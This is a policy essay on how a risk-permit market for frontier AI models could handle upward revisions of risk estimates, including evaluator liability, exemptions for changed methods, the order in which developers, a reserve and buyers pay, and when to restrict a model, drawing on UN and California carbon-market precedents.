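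New developers have no past errors on which to base their first contributions, so the regulator needs another measure. It shouldn't use declared risk alone, because a developer that understated its risk would also contribute less to the reserve. Friedman's measures, such as computing power and revenue, are harder to understate. The regulator could also require larger contributions for models that outsiders have barely tested. Mehta suggests measuring this by counting an hour of testing with full access to a model as five hours with only public access, though the ratio is just a placeholder.

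How much A's contribution rises after an error should depend on how A did compared with other developers. A finding that triples all ten developers' risk estimates is little evidence that A was careless. If only A's estimate triples, A probably missed something that its competitors didn't. The regulator could therefore raise A's contribution only for the part of its revision that exceeds the average for similar models. One drawback is that if all ten developers relied on the same poor test, none of them would have to contribute more.

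Developers could also run the reserve themselves. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours a single specialised insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally owned jointly by the developers. Its inspectors could see test results that A would never show B directly, and would have good reason to challenge a low figure before launch. After launch, the inspectors would want to avoid an upward revision as much as the developers would, so the regulator would still need its own evaluators.

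## When the evaluator erred or the method changed

Before launch, an evaluator approved developer A's declared risk of 20 in a million. If the estimate is now 60 because the evaluator was careless, A could reasonably ask why it should surrender extra permits for somebody else's mistake. A could make a similar complaint if nobody was careless and evaluators now have a better method. Carbon regulators have faced both complaints. Governments failed for about 12 years to agree on when verifiers should replace faulty credits under a United Nations scheme, and California excuses some firms whose figures look wrong only because the method changed.

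### The UN's rule for verifiers

The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, gave credits to projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Industrialised countries could count these credits toward their own targets. An accredited firm checked each project's plan before the mechanism's Executive Board registered the project, and a firm later verified its emission cuts. If a firm made a mistake at either stage, the Board could issue credits for cuts the project had not made.

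Under the original rule for such mistakes, once the Board had suspended a verifier, it could have another firm review the verifier's past reports. If the review found excess credits, the suspended verifier had 30 days to acquire the same number and hand them over for cancellation. The UN's climate change body explains in a technical paper (UNFCCC, 2014) that this implied strict and unlimited liability. The verifier would owe the credits even if it had done nothing wrong, however many there were.

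In November 2009 the Board asked for a procedure to put the rule into practice. The first public draft, in 2010, kept strict liability. By August 2011 the Board's staff had divided up the blame, as UNFCCC's *Procedures to address significant deficiencies* (2011) sets out:

- If the rules had been unclear at the time, nobody was liable for the excess credits.
- If the verifier had misapplied a clear and known rule, the verifier was liable.
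- If the project's participants had caused the excess in a way the verifier couldn't reasonably detect, the Board could give the project fewer credits in future.

This version counted only credits from the five years before the review.

The final draft was gentler still. Under UNFCCC's *Recommendation of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2012), a verifier would have to replace credits only for professional negligence or fraud. The Board would judge the verifier by the rules in force when it submitted its report and the care that experienced verifiers ordinarily take. Nobody could challenge a report more than three years old. A negligent verifier would normally have 90 days to replace the credits, while one that made an honest mistake would only have to correct its report.

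Under the draft, if a figure fixed before the project began was wrong, the firm that had approved it was liable, not the firm that later relied on it. AI evaluators would need a similar rule, because one evaluator might estimate how many people will try to misuse A's model and another might reuse that estimate a year later.

But the 2012 draft left out the cut in future credits for projects whose participants were to blame. If a project deceived a careful verifier, the excess credits would have stayed in use and nobody would have had to replace them.

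### Fees, insurance and the missing tonnes

Verifiers complained that the possible debt was far out of proportion to their earnings. On their behalf, Betzenbichler (2011), in *Call for public input on the draft procedure for addressing significant deficiencies*, proposed capping it at ten times the fee for the work, and at $3 million in total for all the projects under investigation. Even the capped penalty would be heavy, because at a profit margin of 10%, ten times the fee equals the profit on 100 projects.

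A year earlier, Avis (2010), in *Submission from the DOE/AIE Coordination Forum to the CDM Executive Board*, had argued on behalf of the same group of verifiers that strict liability suits manufacturers whose products injure people but does not suit auditors. A verifier could owe credits because a project had lied to it, or because standards had changed since its report. Insurers would struggle to cover such an open-ended debt. Avis also warned that projects would have more reason to mislead verifiers, since they would keep their credits and the verifiers would be liable.

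CMIA (2010), an association of carbon investors, doubted that the Board could collect from verifiers. A verifier with a large debt could leave the industry or might not have the money. Verifiers would probably also ask their clients to promise to reimburse them, which only large developers could afford. The association pointed out that verifiers were already liable for mistakes in the part of the mechanism that let a single programme cover many small projects, and had avoided all but the easy programmes. Its members wanted more projects approved, so this evidence is not neutral, but it is the only report here of how verifiers behaved when they were liable.

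CMIA also claimed that liability for gross negligence would deter bad work as well as strict liability would, since no verifier can prevent a mistake that reasonable care would miss. This seems right for checks that verifiers already know how to do. But strict liability would give them an extra reason to invent better checks, and also a reason to turn away any project they found hard to judge.

The campaign group CDM Watch supported strict liability for a different reason. A credit lets its buyer emit another tonne, so a credit that doesn't represent a real reduction adds to total emissions, whatever the cause. In its *Call for public inputs on the draft Procedures* (2010), CDM Watch therefore insisted that excess credits be replaced whether they resulted from error, negligence or fraud.

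The two sides were mostly arguing about different aims. The 2014 technical paper separates keeping verifiers careful from keeping the total number of credits right, and its options show how hard it is to do both with one payment. Capping the debt makes verifiers insurable but leaves some excess credits in use. Holding verifiers liable only for negligence rewards good work but leaves honest mistakes uncorrected. The paper also considers deducting the missing credits from the project's later ones, which fails if the project stops requesting credits.

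There may have been a practical reason for choosing verifiers. CMIA notes that the Board had no direct legal relationship with the projects' participants, who answered to national governments. The Board did accredit the verifiers, so it had some leverage over them. An AI regulator wouldn't have this problem, because it could impose obligations on A directly.

### What governments adopted

Governments never adopted the procedure. At their meeting in Doha in December 2012, they welcomed the Board's work and left the issue to a wider review of the mechanism's rules, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting* (2013). According to the 2014 paper, nobody had managed to put the original rule into practice, and one option was to delete it, since the mechanism had operated without it. Carbon Market Watch (2016), formerly CDM Watch, was still asking for liability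 rules in May 2016. Negotiators later postponed the review to June 2019 to give priority to the Paris Agreement (UNFCCC, 2020). In Glasgow in 2021, governments ended their consideration of it, according to UNFCCC's *Outcome of CMP 16 and CMA 3 on the related agenda items* (2022).

It therefore seems that no verifier ever had to replace credits under the rule. Avis knew of no case in which the Board had applied it by October 2010, and the 2014 paper found that it was still not in operation. Some verifiers may still have paid for their mistakes, either by settling privately with a client or by using a later option to cancel credits voluntarily. Because the rule was apparently never applied, there is no evidence on whether the threat of having to replace credits would have made verifiers more careful.

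### Liability for AI evaluators

The gap between fee and debt would probably be even wider for AI. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 to assess A's model and keeps a tenth of that as profit. At the earlier price of $1 million per permit, A's 40 missing permits would cost $40 million, the evaluator's profit on 800 assessments. An evaluator that did two assessments a year for each of five developers would need 80 years to earn that much. Under the verifiers' proposal of ten times the fee, the evaluator would owe $5 million, and their $3 million ceiling would reduce that to the price of three permits.

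Strict liability would also distort the estimates. Suppose the evaluator thinks that a later estimate is certain to come and is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100 in a million. If the evaluator approves a figure d and has to buy a permit for each one in a million of shortfall, its expected debt in permits is

(100 − d)² ÷ 160

If the evaluator approved the average estimate of 60, it would owe ten permits on average, or $10 million. To keep its expected debt below its $50,000 profit, it would have to insist on a figure above 97, and A would then surrender more than 97 permits for a model whose average estimate is 60. A could avoid this by finding an evaluator with so little money that it would have almost nothing to lose by approving 20.

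Even a well-funded evaluator would be a poor source of permits, because it has none of its own and may find none for sale. It also can't make A's model safer or switch it off. If the evaluator were a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, taxpayers would pay for the permits.

AI evaluators also depend heavily on what developers let them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Developers who grant more access usually do so under individual contracts, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible. An evaluator that had to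 cover every shortfall would therefore be liable for shortfalls caused by A's deception, which it can't yet rule out.

A rule based on negligence would be fairer, but it needs an agreed standard of care. The UN's draft could refer to an accreditation standard and to what experienced verifiers normally did. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for working with outside AI assessors as "nascent", and recommend an accreditation programme and a body to oversee auditors. Until those exist, a regulator could limit negligence to fairly obvious failures, such as reporting a test that never took place or ignoring a result that contradicts the approved figure.

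Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions stop being true. For permits, this would make it easier to tell who was at fault. If the evaluator wrote that its figure for how often A's safeguards fail came from A, and the figure was wrong, the evaluator would not be to blame unless it had good reason to doubt the figure. A finding can go out of date within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so the regulator would also have to distinguish an outdated assessment from a careless one.

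A should probably surrender the permits, and a negligent evaluator should pay money, up to a modest multiple of its fee. The evaluator could also lose its accreditation, which may worry it more than the payment. The payment should go to the regulator or a common reserve, not to A. Otherwise A could recover part of its costs by choosing a careless evaluator, even though A knew more about its own model than the evaluator did. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to protect good-faith auditors from some legal risks, provided the auditors follow established good practice and the protection doesn't create a "liability gap". This negligence rule would fit that aim, because A would still owe the permits when the evaluator did not have to pay.

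### Three exemptions for changed methods

Sometimes the estimate rises because the accepted method has changed, though neither A nor its evaluator was careless. California's offset programme has the simplest rule for this. According to the text on Justia, a new version of a calculation protocol doesn't invalidate credits that CARB issued under an earlier version. A project that followed the old protocol correctly would keep all its credits, even if the new one would have given it 20% fewer.

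California's fuel standard has a narrower exemption, for producers whose fuel exceeds its certified figure solely because the official calculator changed. They avoid the fourfold charge for 2025 and 2026, and for 2025 they don't lose the ordinary excess credits either.

To prove that the calculator is the cause, a producer must enter operating data for the same period in both versions and have a verifier check both. CARB then uses the smaller exceedance for 2025. Suppose the certified figure is 25 and the new calculator gives 30. The producer loses nothing if the old calculator gives 24. If it gives 27, the exceedance is 2 instead of 5, so a producer that sold a billion megajoules loses 2,000 credits instead of 5,000.

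In the UN's 2011 version, liability depended on whether the rules had been clear, regardless of which calculator a firm used. If the rules had been unclear, nobody was liable. The 2012 draft largely ruled out liability for later changes in method, because it required each report to meet the rules in force when the verifier submitted it. But governments adopted neither version, so only California's exemptions are working precedents.

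The fuel standard's exemption also has a bias that an AI scheme should avoid. CARB calculates refunds for 2025 with the new calculator alone, so a producer gains if its figure falls but can avoid a loss if its figure rises. Suppose an AI regulator did the same, and a new method moved A's estimate from 20 to 30 and B's from 30 to 20. If the regulator excused A and refunded ten permits to B, the two would have surrendered only 40 permits for a total risk of 50.

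### Fair notice against the cap

The case for an exemption is partly about fairness, since A can only follow a method that exists when it declares its risk. CMIA also argues that investors had put money into projects because the Board had registered them, and that reopening those decisions would make investors demand higher returns from later projects. Avis adds that governments had already asked the Board in 2008 not to apply new rules retroactively.

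An exemption could also make better methods easier to introduce, because A would have less to gain from fighting a change that raised its estimate.

On the other side, CDM Watch's argument about excess credits also applies to permits. Excusing A doesn't make its model safer, and the gap is 40 permits whether it came from a lie or from a better calculation. A has also kept the money from selling 30 permits that it turned out to need.

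How serious the gap is depends partly on how the government chose the cap. If it decided that society could tolerate a risk of 50 in a million, a better method has shown that the actual risk is too high. But it might have chosen 50 because existing models needed that many permits under the old method. In that case the number had little meaning apart from the method, and the government would have some reason to recalculate the cap, as long as it did so openly.

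A reasonable compromise is to require extra permits from A only for the period after its estimate is raised. California's fuel standard does something similar, since certified figures based on the new calculator take effect on 1 January 2027. If a new method raised A's estimate to 60 at mid-year, A would owe 20 permits for the next six months and none for the previous six. A three-month notice period would excuse another ten. In both cases, the public bears the extra risk unless the permits A doesn't surrender come from somewhere else, so the regulator should still collect them when A is exempt.

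### New methods and new discoveries

The fuel standard can separate a change in method from a change at the plant because a producer can put the same data into two calculators. AI evaluators could do something similar with the risk model that turns test results into an estimate. Suppose A's model did worse on new safety tests, and evaluators also adopted a new risk model:

| | Old risk model | New risk model |
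|---|---|---|
| Test results at launch | 20 | 30 |
| New test results | 40 | 60 |

A's estimate has risen by 40, from 20 to 60. Under the fuel standard's approach, evaluators would first put the new test results into the old risk model, which gives an estimate of 40. A would owe 20 permits for the new results, and the regulator would excuse the other 20. But evaluators could instead start by putting the launch results into the new risk model, which gives an estimate of 30. The regulator would then excuse only 10 permits, and A would owe 30. The answers differ because the effects of the two changes multiply. The new results double the estimate, and the new risk model raises it by half. Neither order is more correct, so the regulator has to choose one in advance.

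The case is harder when the new results come from a kind of test that didn't exist at launch, such as OpenAI's decoy test. If a regulator treated such a test as a new calculator, it would rerun the old tests, get the old result and excuse the whole increase. The UN's 2011 approach would probably lead to the same outcome, because no rule at the time required developers to use decoys.

That would excuse A from many of the most important revisions. A new fuel calculator changes how a regulator converts a plant's records into emissions, whereas a new AI test can reveal something that A's model could do all along. If A never had to surrender permits for dangers that the launch tests missed, it would have little reason to run any test the regulator didn't require. It could declare a low figure, sell its spare permits and treat every later discovery as a change in method.

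A better question is whether evaluators could have revised the estimate without testing A's model again. For example, if they now think more people would try to build a biological weapon, they can recalculate the risk of every capable model from existing results, so this is a change in method. If they had to test A's model or its safeguards again to find the problem, they discovered something about A's model, and A should owe the permits even if the test is new. But A shouldn't also be fined if it had run every test known at launch.

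Some cases would still be difficult. Evaluators might get a higher score by giving A's model ten times as much computing power on an old test. This counts as a discovery under the rule above, which seems right if A's customers could do the same, but less so if only a government laboratory could afford it. Evaluators might also change a risk model because of what they had just learned from A. A could then argue that its bad result came from a change in method, and the regulator would need to check whether the new assumption had independent support.

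A developer that wants the exemption should have to prove that it qualifies, as fuel producers do. A would need to keep its original test results, the old risk model and a working copy of its AI model with the safeguards it had at launch. But the fuel standard's requirement that an exceedance be "solely" due to the new calculator would be too strict for AI. Test results vary from one run to the next, so A could lose the whole exemption because of a small change. Excusing only the part of the increase that comes from the new risk model would avoid this.

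Suppose the regulator adopts the fuel standard's order of calculation, excuses changes of method only for the past, and accepts the figure of 60 at mid-year. A owes 20 permits for the full year because the new test results reveal a danger present since launch. It owes another ten for the new risk model's effect over the last six months. A would surrender 30 of the 40 missing permits, and the regulator would have to find the other ten elsewhere.

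## In what order developer, reserve and buyers could pay

A regulator could ask developer A for the extra permits first, use a common reserve for whatever A can't cover, and turn to developer B only if permits are still missing. Carbon and fuel markets already set an order like this, but they don't all start with the same party.

### Orders already in use

California's fuel standard has the clearest ranking. Section 95495(b)(5) of its rules, in the text that CARB (2025) published, covers credits that turn out to be invalid:

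1. CARB takes the invalid credits from the firm that generated them, or from another firm that it found responsible for the mistake. That firm has to bring its account back into balance.
2. CARB may then retire credits from a Buffer Account that it controls.
3. If there are still invalid credits left, CARB may take them from any firm that holds them or used to hold them, and that firm has to make up its own shortfall.

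Firms that bought the credits in the official clearance market are exempt from the last step. According to the California Code of Regulations' *Authority to Suspend, Revoke, Modify, or Invalidate*, this exemption began in July 2020. It probably exists because firms use the clearance market when they have to buy by a deadline, so they can't be choosy about sellers. B would be in much the same position whenever it bought permits, because there are so few possible sellers.

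The Buffer Account is mainly a backup. The 2024 version of the California Code of Regulations' *Generating and Calculating Credits and Deficits* lets CARB use it if the responsible firm no longer exists or is otherwise unavailable to reimburse the programme. Much of what it holds came from other firms, including credits they lost by reporting late and balances in closed accounts, so its size has little to do with how many credits are likely to prove invalid.

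CARB also has discretion at each step, so a buyer can't be sure that the reserve will cover a loss before the buyer has to. If several firms have held the same credit, the ranking has no rule for dividing the loss among them. An AI regulator should settle both points before trading starts.

California's offset programme makes users replace credits that were invalid from the start, and turns to the project's operator only if the user has closed. Under the California Code of Regulations, losing forest carbon later isn't a reason to invalidate a credit, so a reserve called the forest buffer usually covers that loss instead.

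The United Nations uses a third order in the credit market it is setting up under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement. Some of these credits represent carbon that projects take out of the air and store, for example in forests. If the carbon escapes for any reason, the UN cancels the same number of credits from a buffer pool. UNFCCC's *Requirements for activities involving removals under the Article 6.4 mechanism* then makes the project's participants "fully liable" for refilling the pool, but only if the loss was avoidable. Buyers don't have to replace any credits.

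UNFCCC's *Addressing non-permanence and reversals in mechanism methodologies* defines an avoidable loss as one caused by factors the participants can influence or control. When a loss is only partly avoidable, UNFCCC's *Elements related to non-permanence and reversals for inclusion in relevant regulatory documents* requires the project to report the avoidable and unavoidable parts separately. Separate reporting would suit the earlier case in which A owed 30 of the 40 missing permits and the regulator excused the other ten. A large enough reserve could cover all 40 immediately, and A would later return 30 permits to it.

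There is little evidence of how these orders work beyond the first step. CARB doesn't seem to publish how often it has used the Buffer Account or pursued later holders under the fuel standard. Firms that used offsets have had to replace some, as in the Scenic View case, but there seems to be no public case of an operator replacing credits because a user had closed. The UN's pool is newer. In July 2026, an expert panel noted in UNFCCC's *Options for implementing the provisions in paragraph 62* that the UN had no procedure yet for stress-testing the pool. It was also still developing the tool that will determine how much each project contributes.

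### Dividing A's 40 permits

Suppose the regulator has saved 25 permits from earlier years, and A and B can buy next year's permits early to cover the debt. If the developer is responsible, A buys all 40 permits. If buyers are responsible, B replaces the 30 permits it bought from A, and A must find the other ten. If the reserve is used, it covers 25 permits, and 15 are still owed.

The table shows how the debt would be split under four orders, depending on how many permits A can afford:

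| Order of payers | A can afford 40 | A can afford only 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, reserve, buyers | A 40 | A 10, reserve 25, B 5 |
| Developer, buyers, reserve | A 40 | A 10, B 30 |
| Buyers, developer, reserve | B 30, A 10 | B 30, A 10 |
| Reserve, developer (as in the UN's rules) | Reserve 25, A 15; A then refills the 25 | Reserve 25, A 10; 5 still missing |

If A can afford only 10 permits, moving buyers ahead of the reserve raises B's share from 5 permits to 30 and uses none of the reserve. Under the UN's order, no one surrenders the last 5 permits because buyers aren't liable, and A still owes the reserve 25.

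Suppose there is a 10% chance that evaluators will raise A's estimate to 60, and a 20% chance that A could then afford only ten permits. B's expected loss on its 30 permits is three permits if buyers surrender theirs first, 0.6 if they do so after the developer, and 0.1 if they do so after both the developer and the reserve. To make up for this, B would want a discount of about 10%, 2% or 0.3% respectively on the purchase price.

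B's actual loss could be larger, because losing permits might force it to switch off its own model. Another developer's mistake might already have emptied the reserve. B would then owe 30 permits even if the reserve came before B in the order.

### Comparing the orders

A good order should restore the cap and make the party with the most knowledge and control pay, if that party has the means. It should also let firms keep trading and leave somebody with a reason to look for bad news. The four orders do differently on these five tests:

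| Test | Developer, reserve, buyers | Developer, buyers, reserve | Reserve, developer | Buyers, developer, reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cap restored? | Yes, if B can find the last few permits | Yes, if B can find up to 30 | Quickly, but only as far as the reserve and A can pay | Yes, if B can find 30 |
| Does the party with most knowledge and control pay? | Yes, as far as it can | Yes, as far as it can | Only if it refills the reserve | Mostly not |
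| Can the payers pay? | Usually, unless the reserve is empty | Less often, because B may have to shut down | Yes, until the reserve runs out | Only if B can find permits |
| Does trade survive? | Probably | Yes, at a discount | Yes | Poorly, if there are few sellers |
| Who has reason to look for bad news? | B, which loses little by reporting A | B before buying, much less afterwards | Other developers before launch, but few afterwards | B before buying, but not afterwards |

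For a national market with a few large developers, the best order seems to be the developer first, then the reserve, then the buyers. The developer has to surrender the extra permits whenever it can, and buyers' risk is small enough that they could trade without inspecting the developer's model. This order works best if the regulator can enforce its decisions and if mistakes mostly affect one developer at a time.

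European carbon law gives some support for protecting buyers. Under a 2011 registry rule in *Chapter V Transactions*, anyone who bought an allowance in good faith owned it outright, even if the seller's title was defective. This rule is about ownership, not wrong declarations, but it has a similar practical benefit in that buyers don't have to investigate the history of every permit.

One advantage of putting buyers ahead of the reserve is that it saves the reserve for a discovery that affects every developer. If A's mistake uses up all 25 permits in March, none will be left when a new jailbreak raises all the risk estimates in June. This order also gives B a reason to ask whether A could pay for a mistake, which is easier for B to judge than whether A's model is safe. It would suit a market with many sellers and good public information about them. California's offset market has had many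 projects to choose from, yet Forest Trends' *California May Void Some Carbon Offsets After Investigation* reports that people often blamed the invalidation rules for thin trading.

If the reserve surrenders permits first, the regulator can restore the cap before anyone settles who was at fault, which would help if A and its evaluator spent a year blaming each other. But the reserve is then lending permits to A, which may never return them. The UN's expert panel thinks the UN climate secretariat may lack the legal power to make participants refill the pool. It also notes that a project could sell its credits soon after receiving them, then refuse to replace any or claim that it can't.

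A national regulator would have more power over A than the UN has over a forest project, but A could still sell its spare permits and run out of money. The UN's rules reduce this problem slightly by cancelling the project's own contributions to the pool before anyone else's. An AI regulator could likewise cancel A's deposit first.

Private insurance probably can't replace the reserve. The UNFCCC panel found that insurers generally exclude avoidable losses, since covering them would encourage carelessness. It suggests buyers could take out the insurance instead. An insurer might be more willing to cover B's possible loss of five permits than A's debt of 40, because B has no control over A's model. The panel also warns that if projects could choose insurance instead of the pool, the safest might leave, making the pool more likely to fail. An AI reserve should therefore be compulsory, even for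 developers that can get cheaper cover elsewhere.

Making buyers surrender extra permits first is best when the permits they bought come from a country that won't enforce corrections. Starting with the developer would then only delay when buyers or the reserve have to do so. Putting buyers first is hard to justify within one country.

The order also affects whether B reports a flaw it discovers in A's model after buying the permits. Suppose B is sure that reporting the flaw would raise A's estimate to 60. With the same one in five chance that A can afford only ten permits, B would expect to lose one permit by reporting if it pays after the reserve, six if it pays before the reserve, and 30 if it pays before everyone else. B might accept losing one permit to get a competitor's dangerous model corrected, but would be much less likely to accept losing 30.

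None of the orders gives A much reason to test its own model after launch, so the regulator would still need outside testers and required re-tests. If a project's monitoring report is still missing 180 days after a late notice, or its annual report after 90 days, the UNFCCC rules treat every credit ever issued for the project as an avoidable loss. An AI regulator needn't go that far, but A's penalty for skipping a required test should be at least as large as its penalty for a bad result.

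### When the regulator should restrict the model instead

The 40-permit debt assumes that A keeps its model running unchanged. But at 60 in a million a year, the model needs more permits than the whole market's yearly cap of 50. Even if A could afford any price, it could run the model all year only by using permits from other years. The regulator might allow this once to settle a past mistake, but couldn't allow it every year without abandoning the cap.

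Withdrawing the model at mid-year would also cut the debt to the ten permits that A can afford, so neither the reserve nor B would have to cover any of it. If safeguards halved the risk instead, A would owe 25 permits, and the reserve could cover the 15 that A can't afford.

The regulator should therefore consider restricting A's model before asking B for permits. Suppose A has surrendered ten permits and the reserve has supplied 25, leaving five missing. At the revised rate, A's model uses five permits a month, so switching it off for one month would close the gap. If B had to cover the gap and couldn't find any permits, it would have to switch off its own model for two months, because that model uses only 2.5 permits a month. If A's model is so valuable that B's should stop instead, A should be able to raise the money to buy B's permits.

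The reserve could pay only for months that have already passed. A would then have to cover the remaining months itself or switch off its model. Otherwise, other developers would help pay for A to keep running a model riskier than A declared.

The regulator would also need to apply A's permits to past use before future use. When the regulator accepts the revised estimate, A has already surrendered ten permits for the second half of the year and can afford to buy ten more. If A could use all 20 for the future, it could run the model for another four months and leave the reserve to cover the 20 permits missing from the first half. Applying them to the past instead covers that shortfall exactly, and A has to switch off the model.

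Surrendering extra permits is enough for small revisions. If A's estimate rose from 20 to 22, A would owe two more permits for the year, and making it withdraw the model would be disproportionate. Withdrawal makes more sense if A misses the deadline for surrendering its permits, or if its model alone would need more permits than the yearly cap allows. It may also be necessary when one discovery raises every developer's estimate and nobody has permits to sell. The European Union's Code of Practice already includes withdrawal, so the obligation wouldn't be completely new.

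Restrictions may need to start before the regulator makes a final decision. The fuel standard's deadlines for a final decision and for buying the missing credits add up to 90 days. If A's model kept running unchanged for that long, it would use about ten more permits than A had declared, which is as many as A can afford. The UN freezes a project's credits when it learns of a possible loss, and CARB can similarly freeze a fuel firm's account. Freezing A's permits would stop A from selling any more of them, but the danger would continue until somebody restricted the model.

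An early restriction could turn out to be a mistake, as CARB's freeze on some of Scenic View's credits did. A may lose customers to a competitor in the meantime, and the regulator can't return them as it can return permits. An early restriction should be as narrow as possible. If the problem was A's hacking ability, for example, the regulator could limit that ability to vetted customers and lift the limit after 30 days unless it had confirmed the finding.

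Excluding a project from a carbon market does less good than switching off A's model. Carbon Market Watch's *CMW recommendations on CMA further guidance to 6.4SBM* (2024) proposed barring participants from all current and future Article 6.4 projects if they didn't refill the buffer pool after an avoidable loss. That threat might persuade them to refill it, but if they still didn't, the carbon would remain in the air. Switching off the model ends the danger from it, as long as A controls every copy.

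Withdrawal shouldn't cancel A's debt for the past, or A could understate its risk and leave the market once evaluators noticed. The UN has a strict rule against a similar escape. If participants want to remove a project with stored carbon from the scheme, they and the buffer pool must together cancel as many credits as the UN ever issued for that storage. A would owe far less, only the ten permits it needed beyond its original 20.

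If A has released the model's weights, ordering A to withdraw the model won't reduce the debt, because others can keep running their copies. The order of payers matters most in this case, since A may earn nothing from those copies and could run out of funds while the debt is still growing. The regulator should therefore require a larger deposit before A publishes the weights, when A can still keep the model on its own servers.
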